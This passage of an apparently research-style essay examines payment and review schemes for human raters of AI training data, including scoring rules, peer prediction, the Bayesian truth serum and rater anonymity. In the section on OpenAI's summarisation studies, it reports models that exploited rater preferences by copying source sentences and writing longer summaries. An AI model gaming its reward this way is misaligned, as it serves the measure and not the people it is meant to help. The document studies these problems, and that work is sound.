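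These categories depend on the researchers' reading of each exchange. The 44 cases also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose them for their large differences. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical items, but the figure is 55% in an appendix that counts far more pairs.

Inattention could explain many of these cases. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording. This makes carelessness alone a less likely explanation, though someone can pass an attention check and still give little thought to a greeting. If the rater has no preference, a bonus for consistency may only reward them for remembering their previous answer.

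### What the 18.6% figure measures

In the same paper, removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The data came from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people on Prolific to rate how harmful 150 chatbot prompts were. They chose borderline cases, aiming for 84% of the prompts to fall in the middle of the range. Majorities flip much more easily on such prompts than on ordinary ones.

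Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how widely a person's ratings varied across requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. This is different from changing an answer to a repeated question, so a careful rater who saw a large difference between a mild request and a serious one on the same theme could count as inconsistent.

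An appendix describes how they tested the effect on majority verdicts. They split the raters at the median for consistency, repeatedly drew five people for each request, and compared the majority verdicts with those from samples of all raters. Verdicts changed for 17 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the less consistent half. The headline figure may combine the two comparisons, since they add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%.

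The more consistent half also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Dropping the other half would therefore reduce noise but also make the collector's standard stricter. The data don't show which half was more accurate, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Minority views and hard cases

Filtering raters by their answers can remove the wrong people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filtering methods on two datasets. Earlier quality checks had identified the spammers in both, meaning people who gave worthless answers. In one dataset, 123 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations, and the other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers. Spammers made up 15% of the first group and 19% of the second.

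The methods often removed people who disagreed with the majority instead of spammers. On the survey, none of them did better than treating everyone as genuine. Once a method had removed more than about 5% of participants, the average answer moved further from the genuine participants' average. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than choose at random. On questions that divide people, someone who always gives the most popular answer can agree with others more often than an honest dissenter.

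These results come from only two datasets, and the earlier checks may have misjudged some people. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as time spent or test questions with unambiguous answers. Golden questions avoid some of the problem only if their answers are unambiguous. Suppose a careful rater holds a minority view on four of the 20 golden questions and has a 10% chance of matching the official answer on each of those four. Even with 90% accuracy on the other 16, this rater passes 8% of the time, compared with 23% for the careless rater.

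A collector can reduce this risk by using only questions with undisputed answers, but these are a weaker test of difficult work. The lawyer might earn the bonus by rejecting answers that invent a statute, without ever spending the extra minutes needed to notice a missing exception to the sick-leave rules. The collector could turn a legal question like that one into a harder golden question by first paying several experts to agree on an answer. That won't work for two replies that differ mainly in tone, because careful people may never agree on which is better.

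## Payment rules that make honest answers pay best

Golden questions reward raters for picking the right answer, but careful raters are often unsure. A collector can instead ask raters how sure they are, and pay them with a formula that pays the most for honest answers.

### Paying for a stated probability

Suppose a court will decide next month whether the sick-leave exception applies, and the employment lawyer thinks there is a 70% chance that it does. The collector asks the lawyer for a probability and pays according to a scoring rule, a formula that calculates the payment from the stated probability and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if people maximise their expected payment by stating the probability they believe.

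Some reasonable-looking formulas aren't proper. Suppose the lawyer states a probability q, and the collector pays q dollars if the exception applies and 1 − q dollars if it doesn't. The lawyer expects $0.58 for saying 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and $0.70 for saying 100%, so exaggerating earns more on average.

The quadratic scoring rule fixes this by squaring the error, as Hao and Duan's method of weighting raters does:

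payment if the exception applies = 1 − (1 − q)²

payment if it doesn't = 1 − q²

If the lawyer says 70%, the payment is 0.91 or 0.51, and the expected payment is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Saying 100% pays either 1 or 0, so the expected payment is 0.70. Saying 50% pays 0.75 whatever the court decides.

In general, someone who believes p and states q expects to receive

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

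The last term is the expected payment lost by misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p. The rest of the expected payment depends on how much the person knows. If reading the case law would leave the lawyer 95% sure one way or the other, the expected payment would rise from 0.79 to about 0.95, so the rule also rewards effort.

A small lie costs little, though: saying 80% instead of 70% lowers the lawyer's expected payment by 0.01 of the maximum. A bigger lie may still pay if the lawyer has a second goal. Suppose the lawyer is 70% sure that Answer B is the accurate one, but siding with a reviewer who prefers A is worth $8 in future work, as in the earlier example. Saying 30% instead of 70% lowers the expected payment by 0.4² = 0.16 of the maximum, so the maximum would have to exceed $50 per comparison before honesty paid better.

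### When explaining the rule backfires

People who dislike risk may prefer the guaranteed 0.75 to an uncertain payment that is higher on average. To avoid this, economists often use the same formula to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Answering 70% then gives a 91% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 51% chance if it doesn't. In theory, anyone who wants the best chance of winning should state their real belief, however they feel about risk.

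Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested this on students at the University of Pittsburgh in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). A computer picked a red or a blue urn. The researchers told the students the chance of red, such as eight in ten, and then asked them to state that chance, with an $8 prize at stake. An honest student only had to repeat the number. The researchers told everyone that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, but varied how much else they explained across groups of about 60 students.

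| What the students learned about the prize | False reports, all questions | False reports when the odds weren't even |
|---|---|---|
| The exact chance of winning for any answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only that accuracy gave the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Explaining the incentive in full roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Of the fully informed students, 15% gave the true odds every time, compared with 50% of those who were told no details. The fully informed students' false answers tended to be closer to 50% than the true odds were.

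The payoffs suggest why. When the chance of red was 80%, saying 70% reduced the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. It still looks like a good trade, because it raised the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn was blue and lowered it only from 96% to 91% if the urn was red. Some students wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Students who disliked risk were no more likely to do this than others.

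A collector could tell raters that accuracy pays best and leave out the details. Only one of the 60 students who had no details asked for them. But raters who do the job for weeks will learn from their earnings. In another group, students started without the details but saw after each round what chance of winning their answers gave them. The share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

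The pull towards 50% would shrink the gaps between answers that a reward model learns from stated probabilities. If a rater believes 80% and says 70%, the learned gap falls from 1.39 to 0.85. Danz and colleagues also showed that the bias can change a study's conclusions. They repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, and found that men were more confident than women only when participants didn't see the details of the payment rule.

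*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias, but only by reanalysing the same data. Danz and colleagues themselves cite earlier studies in which proper rules worked better than improper ones and incentives worked better than none. More recent evidence is less favourable. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon of such rules with simply asking people what they believe, which suggests that the rules' theoretical advantages don't always produce better data.

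### What very large bonuses change

Even a perfect scoring rule can only reveal what someone believes. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested whether very high stakes also make people's beliefs more accurate. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. Other problems tested whether students were influenced by irrelevant numbers when making estimates, and whether they considered how rare a disease was when interpreting a positive test.

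The researchers randomly assigned sessions to a bonus of about $1.30 or about $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus exceeded the median student's monthly income. Students spent about 40% longer on each question for the larger bonus, but their accuracy improved significantly on only one of the six types of task, trick questions like the one about the bat and ball. Error rates with the larger bonus still ranged from 40% to 90%. The 68 researchers and graduate-level students who forecast the results expected performance to improve by about 25% between the standard bonus and the large one.

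This fits the proofreading and transcription experiments described earlier, in which a bonus helped only where extra effort improved the work. High stakes could still help when contributors give answers they think are wrong because they want to please a reviewer. The experiment in Nairobi doesn't test that, because the students had no such reason to misreport.

### Paying question writers for agreement and difficulty

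Many questions will never get a court ruling, but other experts can check the answers. GPQA, the science test mentioned earlier, based its bonuses on such checks. Question writers earned more when other experts in the field reached the same answer, and also when skilled people from other fields failed to find it. The people who attempted the questions earned bonuses for correct answers, which gave them a reason to try.

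An example with invented amounts shows why a collector needs to reward both outsiders' errors and experts' agreement. Two experts and three outsiders attempt each question. The question's writer gets $10 for every outsider who misses the official answer. The combined rule adds $25 for every expert who gives that answer.

| Question | Experts who match | Outsiders who match | Expected bonus for difficulty alone | Expected combined bonus |
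|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and hard | 80% | 30% | $21 | $61 |
| Sound but easy | 95% | 90% | $3 | $50.50 |
| Wrong answer key | 10% | 10% | $27 | $32 |

If the collector rewards only difficulty, a question with a wrong answer key earns the most. The combined bonus makes a sound, hard question worth almost twice as much as a faulty one, so the writer has a reason to recheck the key before submitting it. But experts can share a mistake, and a writer who has found an error in the standard textbook would earn less for the correct answer than for the textbook's.

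### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays contributors according to how their answers relate statistically to other people's. It needs no answer key, so a collector can use it even when asking contributors to compare two replies that differ mainly in tone.

The original version, from 2005, builds on a scoring rule. Suppose past data show that when one lawyer honestly prefers A, another picks A 60% of the time, and when the first prefers B, the other picks A 30% of the time. The collector treats a vote for A as a forecast that the other lawyer has a 60% chance of picking A, and a vote for B as a forecast of 30%. It pays each lawyer for the accuracy of this forecast, using the quadratic scoring rule. A lawyer who prefers A expects to earn 0.76 by voting for A and 0.67 by voting for B. One who prefers B expects to earn 0.79 by voting for B and 0.70 by voting for A.

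Those figures assume that the other lawyer is honest. If every lawyer picks B without reading anything, each earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, more than any of them could expect from honest work. A lawyer who switched to A alone would earn only 0.64. Everyone picking B is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) that honesty is an equilibrium in these schemes but typically not the best-paid one.

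A later version, called correlated agreement, removes the reward for always giving the same answer. It pays raters based on how often they agree on the same question, minus how often their answers to different questions match. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, show why this is needed with a set of messages of which only 5% are toxic. If raters are right 90% of the time, two honest ones agree on 82% of messages. Someone who labels everything "not toxic" agrees with an honest rater on 86%, and so earns more under simple agreement. Under correlated agreement, that person scores zero, because their answers also match the honest rater's answers to different questions 86% of the time. Two honest raters' answers to different questions match about 76% of the time, so they score 0.06.

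This works only if one rater's honest answer helps predict another's answer to the same question. For example, two lawyers who read the same clause will tend to notice the same exception. But two people with unrelated tastes in poetry will both score about zero, however carefully they read the poems.

Peer prediction can reward agreement based on shared information that has nothing to do with quality. If every lawyer knows that the reviewer likes citations, they can all pick whichever answer has more. They will then agree on every pair, and the correction won't remove the reward because the answer with more citations varies from pair to pair. Peer prediction can therefore strengthen the shared second goals that do the most damage to a reward model.

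The guarantees also depend on how the collector turns scores into money. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that traditional schemes give honesty the highest average score, which is enough only if each extra point is worth the same to the rater. Suppose honesty always scores 5, and a trick scores 0 or 8 with equal probability. Honesty has the higher average, but if the collector pays a bonus for scoring at least 7, only the trick can earn it. They find that no existing scheme avoids this problem without strong assumptions. For questions with two possible answers, they propose a scheme that does, making honesty at least as likely as any other strategy to reach any given pass mark.

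### The Bayesian truth serum

Raters with minority opinions have a particular reason to distrust any payment based on other people's answers. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a scheme that rewards answers for being more common than people predicted, rather than for being common. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

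ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is a geometric mean. If 30% of lawyers pick B and they had predicted 20%, everyone who picked B scores ln 1.5 = 0.41. If the other 70% pick A and the prediction was 80%, they score −0.13. The minority earns more. A separate payment for accurate predictions gives people a reason to predict honestly.

The scheme works because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose the lawyers know that either 10% or 30% of their profession prefers B, and consider both equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a lawyer who prefers B thinks 30% is the more likely figure and predicts 25% on average, while one who prefers A predicts about 19%. The lawyer who prefers B therefore expects B to be more common than the average prediction, which includes the lower guesses of people who prefer A. Averaging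 over both possibilities, that lawyer expects a score of about 0.12 for saying B and −0.07 for saying A. A lawyer who prefers A expects about 0.01 for honestly saying A and −0.20 for saying B.

An agreement test would instead reward the lawyer who prefers B for saying A. The truth serum's incentive may still be too weak if the lawyer has another reason to say A. If saying A would bring $8 of future work from a reviewer who likes A, the collector would have to pay the lawyer about $42 for each point of score to outweigh it.

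The argument also assumes that there are many respondents, that they start with the same beliefs about the population, and that everyone else answers honestly. Few raters could check the logic, so most would have to trust the collector's word that honesty pays.

### Tests with people

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) ran the best-known test of the Bayesian truth serum in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists. More of them admitted to questionable research practices when the truth serum rewarded honest answers, and the increase was greater for practices that respondents considered harder to defend.

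Nobody could check the admissions, but psychologists had little reason to confess to things they hadn't done, so the extra admissions were probably honest. John and colleagues also asked respondents to judge how common each practice was and how honestly others would answer. For some practices, prevalence estimates based on those judgments approached 100%. The experiment doesn't show whether the formula itself mattered. Respondents couldn't calculate their scores without everyone else's answers, so being told that honesty paid may have been enough.

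A 2011 experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen compared social and financial incentives for online workers analysing the content of a website. Workers were more accurate when they had to think about how their peers would respond and their pay depended on it, though accuracy also varied considerably with the difficulty of the task. According to Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) in *Trick or Treat*, one of the financial incentives came with a description of the truth serum, but the experiment did not evaluate the scheme. Thinking about peers may have made workers consider the question more carefully, whatever the payment formula.

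Simpler schemes have also had some success. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014) reports experiments on Mechanical Turk with a bonus called the peer truth serum, which can correct biases that workers share. The bonus increased accuracy by up to 80%. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) replaced the formula with a bet. People decide whether to obtain costly information about a yes-or-no question, then bet on whether "yes" answers will be more or less common than expected. Someone whose information points to "yes" should expect others to find the same, and bet on "more". The bet motivated people to obtain the information in one experiment and to reveal it in another. A collector could explain this bet to raters much more easily than a logarithmic score.

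The most discouraging results come from Gao, Mao and colleagues, who had online workers play a peer prediction game repeatedly. Players in groups of three imagined trick-or-treating at a house that gave out M&M's and gummy bears. Each player saw one sweet and then claimed to have seen one kind or the other. The players knew how often each type of house gave out each sweet, so their own sweet helped them predict what the others had received. They couldn't talk to one another, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round.

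In one version, a player earned $1.50 if they and a randomly chosen partner both said M&M's, $1.20 if both said gummy bears, and $0.10 or $0.30 if they disagreed. Players in an honest group could expect to earn $0.91 each per round. Over 20 rounds, the share of games in which everyone said M&M's regardless of what they had received rose from 8% to about 46%. About 5% of games ended with everyone honest.

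When both kinds of agreement paid $1.50, 36% of games settled on gummy bears, the more common sweet. The researchers tried to prevent this in groups of four by changing the payments so that unanimous answers either paid badly or gave each player a reason to switch. Players then seldom settled on a single answer, but none of those games settled on honesty either. Two-thirds of the people who played alone for a flat $0.90 a round were honest throughout.

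That comparison is a little unfair to peer prediction, because people on flat pay couldn't see anyone else's claims and had nobody to coordinate with. Honesty also took no effort in this game, since players only had to name the sweet on their screen. But a lawyer on flat pay would still be tempted to skip ten minutes of reading. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit work in which honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour.

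Coordination should be harder in a large pool of raters who don't see one another's answers, but workers share advice, as the Venezuelan guides to labelling tasks showed. Those who use the same chatbot can also give matching answers without communicating.

### Agreement scores when raters share a chatbot

When raters consult the same chatbot, a collector who rewards agreement may pay them more for copying than for judging.

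Suppose a chatbot picks A in half of all comparisons and B in the other half. In one-fifth of them it misses something that people tend to notice. Careful raters disagree with it 80% of the time on those pairs and 10% of the time on the rest. The following scores assume that everyone who copies gets identical answers:

| Two raters | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement within each chatbot answer |
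|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge | 79% | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| One judges, one copies | 76% | 0.26 | 0 |
| Both copy | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

Subtracting agreement on different questions doesn't help when raters copy the chatbot, because its answer changes from pair to pair. Once about 12% of raters copy it, a rater who copies can expect a higher correlated-agreement score than one who judges each pair. Careful raters would then have a financial reason to copy too.

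The last column shows the method that Zhang, Pang and colleagues proposed in June 2025. The collector gets labels from a chatbot and compares raters only across questions to which the chatbot gave the same answer. Where the chatbot picked A, raters who copy it also pick A every time. They agree as often on different questions as on the same one, so their score is zero. Two careful raters still earn something when both notice a problem that the chatbot missed.

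The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers. Two ordinary raters and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, had judged each pair. The researchers replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most popular label. They varied the share of each type from 0% to 20%. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen original rater would score higher than a randomly chosen cheat, which would be 0.5 if the method did no better than guessing.

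The new method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four alternatives, including simple agreement and ordinary correlated agreement. In the mixtures where each method did worst, the new method still scored about 0.77, but the alternatives scored 0.45 or below, so they tended to rank the cheats above the people. The new method's advantage was much smaller when raters labelled messages as hateful, offensive or toxic. On toxicity, for example, it averaged 0.91 and ordinary correlated agreement averaged 0.89.

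These cheats were simulated, and some of the original raters may have cheated too. Some original raters scored below the average simulated cheat, so a low score doesn't prove cheating. The method also works less well if the collector's chatbot differs from the one raters use. When the collector isn't sure which chatbot raters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each likely model and taking the lowest. Older methods can work better when few people copy a chatbot or each person uses a different one.

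A determined cheat could also mix their own judgment with the chatbot's to raise their score. The researchers prove this is possible whenever chatbot answers share patterns that the collector's labels don't capture, and their data suggest that such patterns are common. They also warn that if AI became much better than people at the task, the method could reward people's shared mistakes, because those might be what people still agreed on.

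The same approach might work against other shared habits. A collector who suspects that raters are counting citations could compare raters only across pairs in which the same side has more citations. Raters who always pick that side would then score zero. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and the collector would have to guess the habit in advance.

### No published trial with preference raters

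No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used peer prediction or the Bayesian truth serum to pay people for comparing chatbot answers. In the closest experiment, Liu and colleagues offered 90 raters a bonus, but the bonus depended on golden questions.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to the models themselves, using it to score language models' answers and then training the models on the scores. According to the paper, the biggest obstacle to practical use is the assumption that everyone starts with the same beliefs, and it proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can take the place of that assumption. A model in training adjusts to whatever reward it receives, without having to understand the formula or trust the developer, so the result is weak evidence of how a lawyer would respond to the same payments.

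A trial with people could randomly assign raters to a flat fee, a bonus for agreement or the Bayesian truth serum, and tell all of them that the reviewer likes citations. In some of the pairs, the answer with more citations would contain a legal error that experts had confirmed in advance. The researchers could then count how often each group chose the faulty answer. They would need the flat-fee group to tell whether the more complicated payments helped, since flat pay produced the most honest answers in the trick-or-treat game.

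## Changing who sees an answer and what depends on it

Payment rules have to make honesty worth more to a rater than any competing goal, which can be expensive. When siding with a reviewer was worth $8 of future work to the employment lawyer, a scoring rule had to offer more than $50 per comparison before honesty paid better. If the reviewer never saw the lawyer's answer, or had no say over the lawyer's future work, the lawyer would no longer have that $8 incentive and a flat fee might be enough. Most evidence on such designs comes from scientific journals and online marketplaces rather than AI data work.

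### Paying and talking to raters differently

Two early OpenAI studies of summarisation come closest to a before-and-after comparison for people who rate AI output. Their models are long obsolete, but the papers describe the raters in unusual detail. In the first, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Freelancers working through Scale AI picked the best of four summaries, and the main models learned from 60,000 of these choices.

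The resulting models mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The freelancers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, and they liked the first three sentences of the original even more.

The raters may have had a good reason to prefer copied text. Their instructions were to penalise false statements and didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers judged 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But accuracy doesn't easily explain why raters also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues point out that checking for copying is very easy, so a rater who mainly does that can work quickly.

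Scale checked freelancers with golden questions, which were hidden items on which several trusted raters had agreed, and removed those who did badly on them. These questions failed to catch the shortcut. A rater who takes a shortcut can pass this test if the shortcut usually leads to the trusted raters' answer. The golden questions also used summaries from the untrained model, so they looked less and less like the ordinary items as training went on. The model also learned from labels soon after they arrived, so a bad rater's choices could affect the reward model before Scale noticed the rater.

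The raters also had no way to raise an alarm. In another experiment, a bug reversed the reward, and the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, which the instructions told raters to mark very low. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop a training run, just as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to stop an assembly line.

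For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, published the following year, OpenAI worked with raters much more closely. It paid them by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. It also paid for their training, during which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and occasionally discuss disagreements on a video call. Before comparing two summaries, they had to write what each seemed to mean without seeing the original post, which made it harder to skip reading the summaries.

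| Agreement on Reddit summaries | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 25% | 50% |
| Rater and researcher | 38% | 77% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% |

(The main text of the 2019 paper gives 46% for raters and researchers, but its appendix lists that as the figure for two raters.)

Chance agreement is higher with two options, so the raw figures exaggerate the improvement. As a share of the possible agreement above chance, raters' agreement with researchers rose from 17% in 2019 to 54% in 2020, while researchers' agreement with one another went from 48% to 46%. The 77% covers summaries from a single model, but the 73% given earlier for the whole training set still puts raters level with the researchers.

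The change is large, but the two studies can't show what caused it. Besides training raters and talking to them, OpenAI collected labels in batches, built its own rating website, used larger models and left ties out of the agreement figures. The 2019 paper doesn't report how Scale paid its freelancers, so hourly pay may not have been new. Discussion alone can also raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment. The researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

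The new arrangement also gave raters a second goal, matching the researchers' judgments, and they could learn the researchers' tastes in the chat room and on video calls. OpenAI kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and dismissed the lowest performers. There is little evidence that selecting for agreement helped much, since leaving out the raters who agreed least didn't make the reward model more accurate. Even with closer supervision, the model learned to write longer summaries because raters preferred them. The extra length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over one trained only on demonstrations.

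### Private and simultaneous ratings

Keeping ratings private reduces the reward for telling people what they want to hear. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online labour market where employers rate freelancers after each job. The share of jobs with a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The researchers attribute more than half of the rise in average scores to falling standards rather than better work. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

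The platform then added a private question about whether the employer would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other employers. About 15% answered "definitely not" or "probably not", yet fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer in public. Of those who would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28.4% gave four or more stars. Hardly any employers gave a favourable private answer and a low public rating. The same employers were rating the same jobs, so the gap is fairly direct evidence that publicity changed what they said. The comparison is imperfect because an employer might admire someone's skills and still not want to work with them again.

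Employers may inflate public ratings because they fear retaliation or because they don't want to hurt a freelancer's income. A later change at the platform helps to separate these motives. In March 2015 it began publishing averages of the private scores, updating them only after five new ratings so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which score. Employers still had little reason to fear retaliation, but their scores now affected freelancers' prospects.

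The private scores began to rise, exceeding what the employers' written comments predicted by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, and the gap grew over the following months. The effect is small, but it suggests that anonymity isn't enough to prevent inflated scores when a rater knows that a low score will hurt somebody. Filippas and colleagues also consider another explanation, that freelancers began telling employers how much the private scores mattered.

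In AI data work, the problem is most likely where contributors grade one another, since a rater can't hurt a chatbot's prospects in this way. A reviewer who knows that a rejection could cost a colleague their only income has a reason to approve weak work, which then goes into the training data. Reviewers would probably be more candid if their scores never affected anyone's job, but the data collector would need another way to decide whom to keep.

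Airbnb tried a smaller change, which Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018) describe in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*. Hosts and guests review each other, and the second reviewer could originally read the first review before writing their own. In a randomised experiment, Airbnb hid both reviews from some pairs until both people had submitted or a deadline passed.

Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that guests in these pairs wrote negative comments 12% more often and hosts 17% more often. But guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, apparently because they could no longer punish a host for a lukewarm review. Hiding the reviews seems to have removed some insincere praise and retaliation. Guests' average rating fell by only 0.25%.

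Fradkin and colleagues found that franker reviews brought no measurable reduction in adverse selection, which occurs when poor sellers thrive because buyers can't tell them from good ones. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin describes similarly disappointing results from paying guests to write reviews. The extra reviews were more negative than unpaid ones but less closely related to quality. Making raters more critical therefore doesn't necessarily make their feedback more accurate.

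Having raters answer simultaneously might still help with consensus meetings like those Google's contract raters described. If each rater must submit an answer before seeing the other's, the collector keeps two independent judgments even when the more forceful rater wins the argument.

### Signed and anonymous peer review

Like expert raters, scientific peer reviewers judge other people's work, usually without a known right answer, and may care what colleagues think of their judgment. Researchers have run randomised trials on the effects of revealing reviewers' names.

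*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a 2022 AI conference that randomly assigned papers and reviewers to online discussions where reviewers either could or could not see one another's names. Authors never learned who the reviewers were. When reviewers could see names, final decisions were closer to senior reviewers' scores, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 25. The discussion managers knew everyone's identity in both groups, so the difference probably came from how reviewers treated one another.

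Reviewers also posted slightly more when they were anonymous, 0.53 times per paper compared with 0.46. Nearly all the increase came from senior reviewers, although the researchers had expected anonymity to encourage junior ones. Politeness didn't change noticeably. The trial can't show which decisions were better, since senior reviewers may have been right more often.

Medical journals have tested a different kind of exposure, mostly by revealing reviewers' names to authors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined seven randomised comparisons of named and anonymous review. Named reviewers wrote slightly better reports, by about 0.14 standard deviations, with no clear difference in time spent. They were also less likely to recommend rejection, with an odds ratio of 0.56. If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting half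 of all papers, named reviewers would recommend rejecting about 36%.

Trials disagree about whether signed peer reviews are better than unsigned ones. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* describes a trial at the *BMJ* that found no significant difference in quality, and another at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* in which signed reports scored 5.5% higher. According to *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*, signed reports in the psychiatry trial were also more courteous, took longer to write and recommended publication more often. Only 76% of reviewers in that trial agreed to sign, so requiring signatures on feedback for AI training might drive away about a quarter of experts, who may be the harshest critics.

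These results fit together fairly well if the effect of naming a reviewer depends on who learns the name. Naming reviewers to authors encourages leniency because authors benefit from lenient reviews, while naming them to one another encourages deference to reputation and seniority. Publishing transcripts of central bank meetings likewise seemed to make newer members better prepared but more conformist. A collector who wants careful explanations and independent votes could let the research team see who wrote each explanation, but hide raters' names from one another and from anyone whose work they judge. None of these trials tested that combination.

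### Making raters live with the result

A collector can make raters bear some of the consequences of their answers instead of hiding those consequences from them. Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2019) did this in *Boomerang*, on a crowd work platform where task posters and workers rate each other. Task posters often give everyone high marks because a low one may bring complaints. Under Boomerang, workers who get a high rating from a task poster also get early access to that poster's next tasks, so a poster who overrates a bad worker is likely to get more bad work.

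In one experiment, 35 experienced task posters rated workers on three sets of tasks, using either Boomerang or ordinary ratings. They then made ten private choices, each for the best of three workers. From the earlier ratings, the researchers correctly predicted an average of 4.6 of the ten choices with Boomerang and 3.9 with ordinary ratings, compared with 3.3 expected from guessing. People using ordinary ratings had given the top mark to about 15 of the 21 workers they rated, which left little to distinguish those workers from one another. People using Boomerang had given it to about nine.

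The results were similar when 42 workers rated task posters and those ratings determined which tasks appeared first in the workers' own lists. The predictions were correct for 5.6 choices with Boomerang and 4.5 without it.

The experiments were small, and the first simulated the later matching. Boomerang's buttons also stated what each rating would do, while the ordinary buttons were labelled only "like", "default" and "don't like", so the clearer wording may explain some of the improvement. Garg and Johari (2019) tested wording separately, in a randomised trial on an online labour market, as a way to make ratings less inflated.

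An AI version might give the employment lawyer an assistant trained on the lawyer's own ratings. If the lawyer kept choosing answers full of useless citations to please a reviewer, the assistant would put such citations in the lawyer's own drafts. This could work for a personal assistant or one shared by a small firm. On a project with 300 raters, though, the lawyer's choices would change the model too little to notice.

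A rater who is affected by the result also has a new reason to pursue their own interests. The lawyer might prefer dense legal shorthand that saves time at work, although an employee facing dismissal would need a plain explanation. If several people share the assistant, each may gain by exaggerating their preferences. Boomerang largely avoids this because each person's ratings mainly affect whom that person works with.

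### Separating appraisal from data collection

In the earlier example with 100 pairs, the lawyer had a financial reason to hide their real judgment on 50 of them. If those 50 comparisons had no effect on the lawyer's future work, that reason would disappear and the collector would get the lawyer's real judgment on all 50.

Collectors already partly separate the answers they use to judge contributors from the answers they use for training. Scale didn't put the answers to its quality-control questions into the training data. But the freelancers weren't supposed to know which questions were tests, so they had reason to treat every question as one. OpenAI went further with a voluntary, anonymous survey of its summarisation raters' backgrounds, which it said wouldn't affect hiring or firing. It could have made the same promise to collect second opinions on a sample of summaries, then compared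 them with the answers raters gave when their work was being judged.

But without appraisal, paying per task gives the lawyer even more reason to skim, so the collector would probably have to pay by the hour. The collector could instead keep appraisal but base it only on golden questions with undisputed answers, so that nobody loses work over a close call. No trial with AI raters has measured whether either change gains more in honesty than it loses in effort.

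### Letting raters answer "cannot tell"

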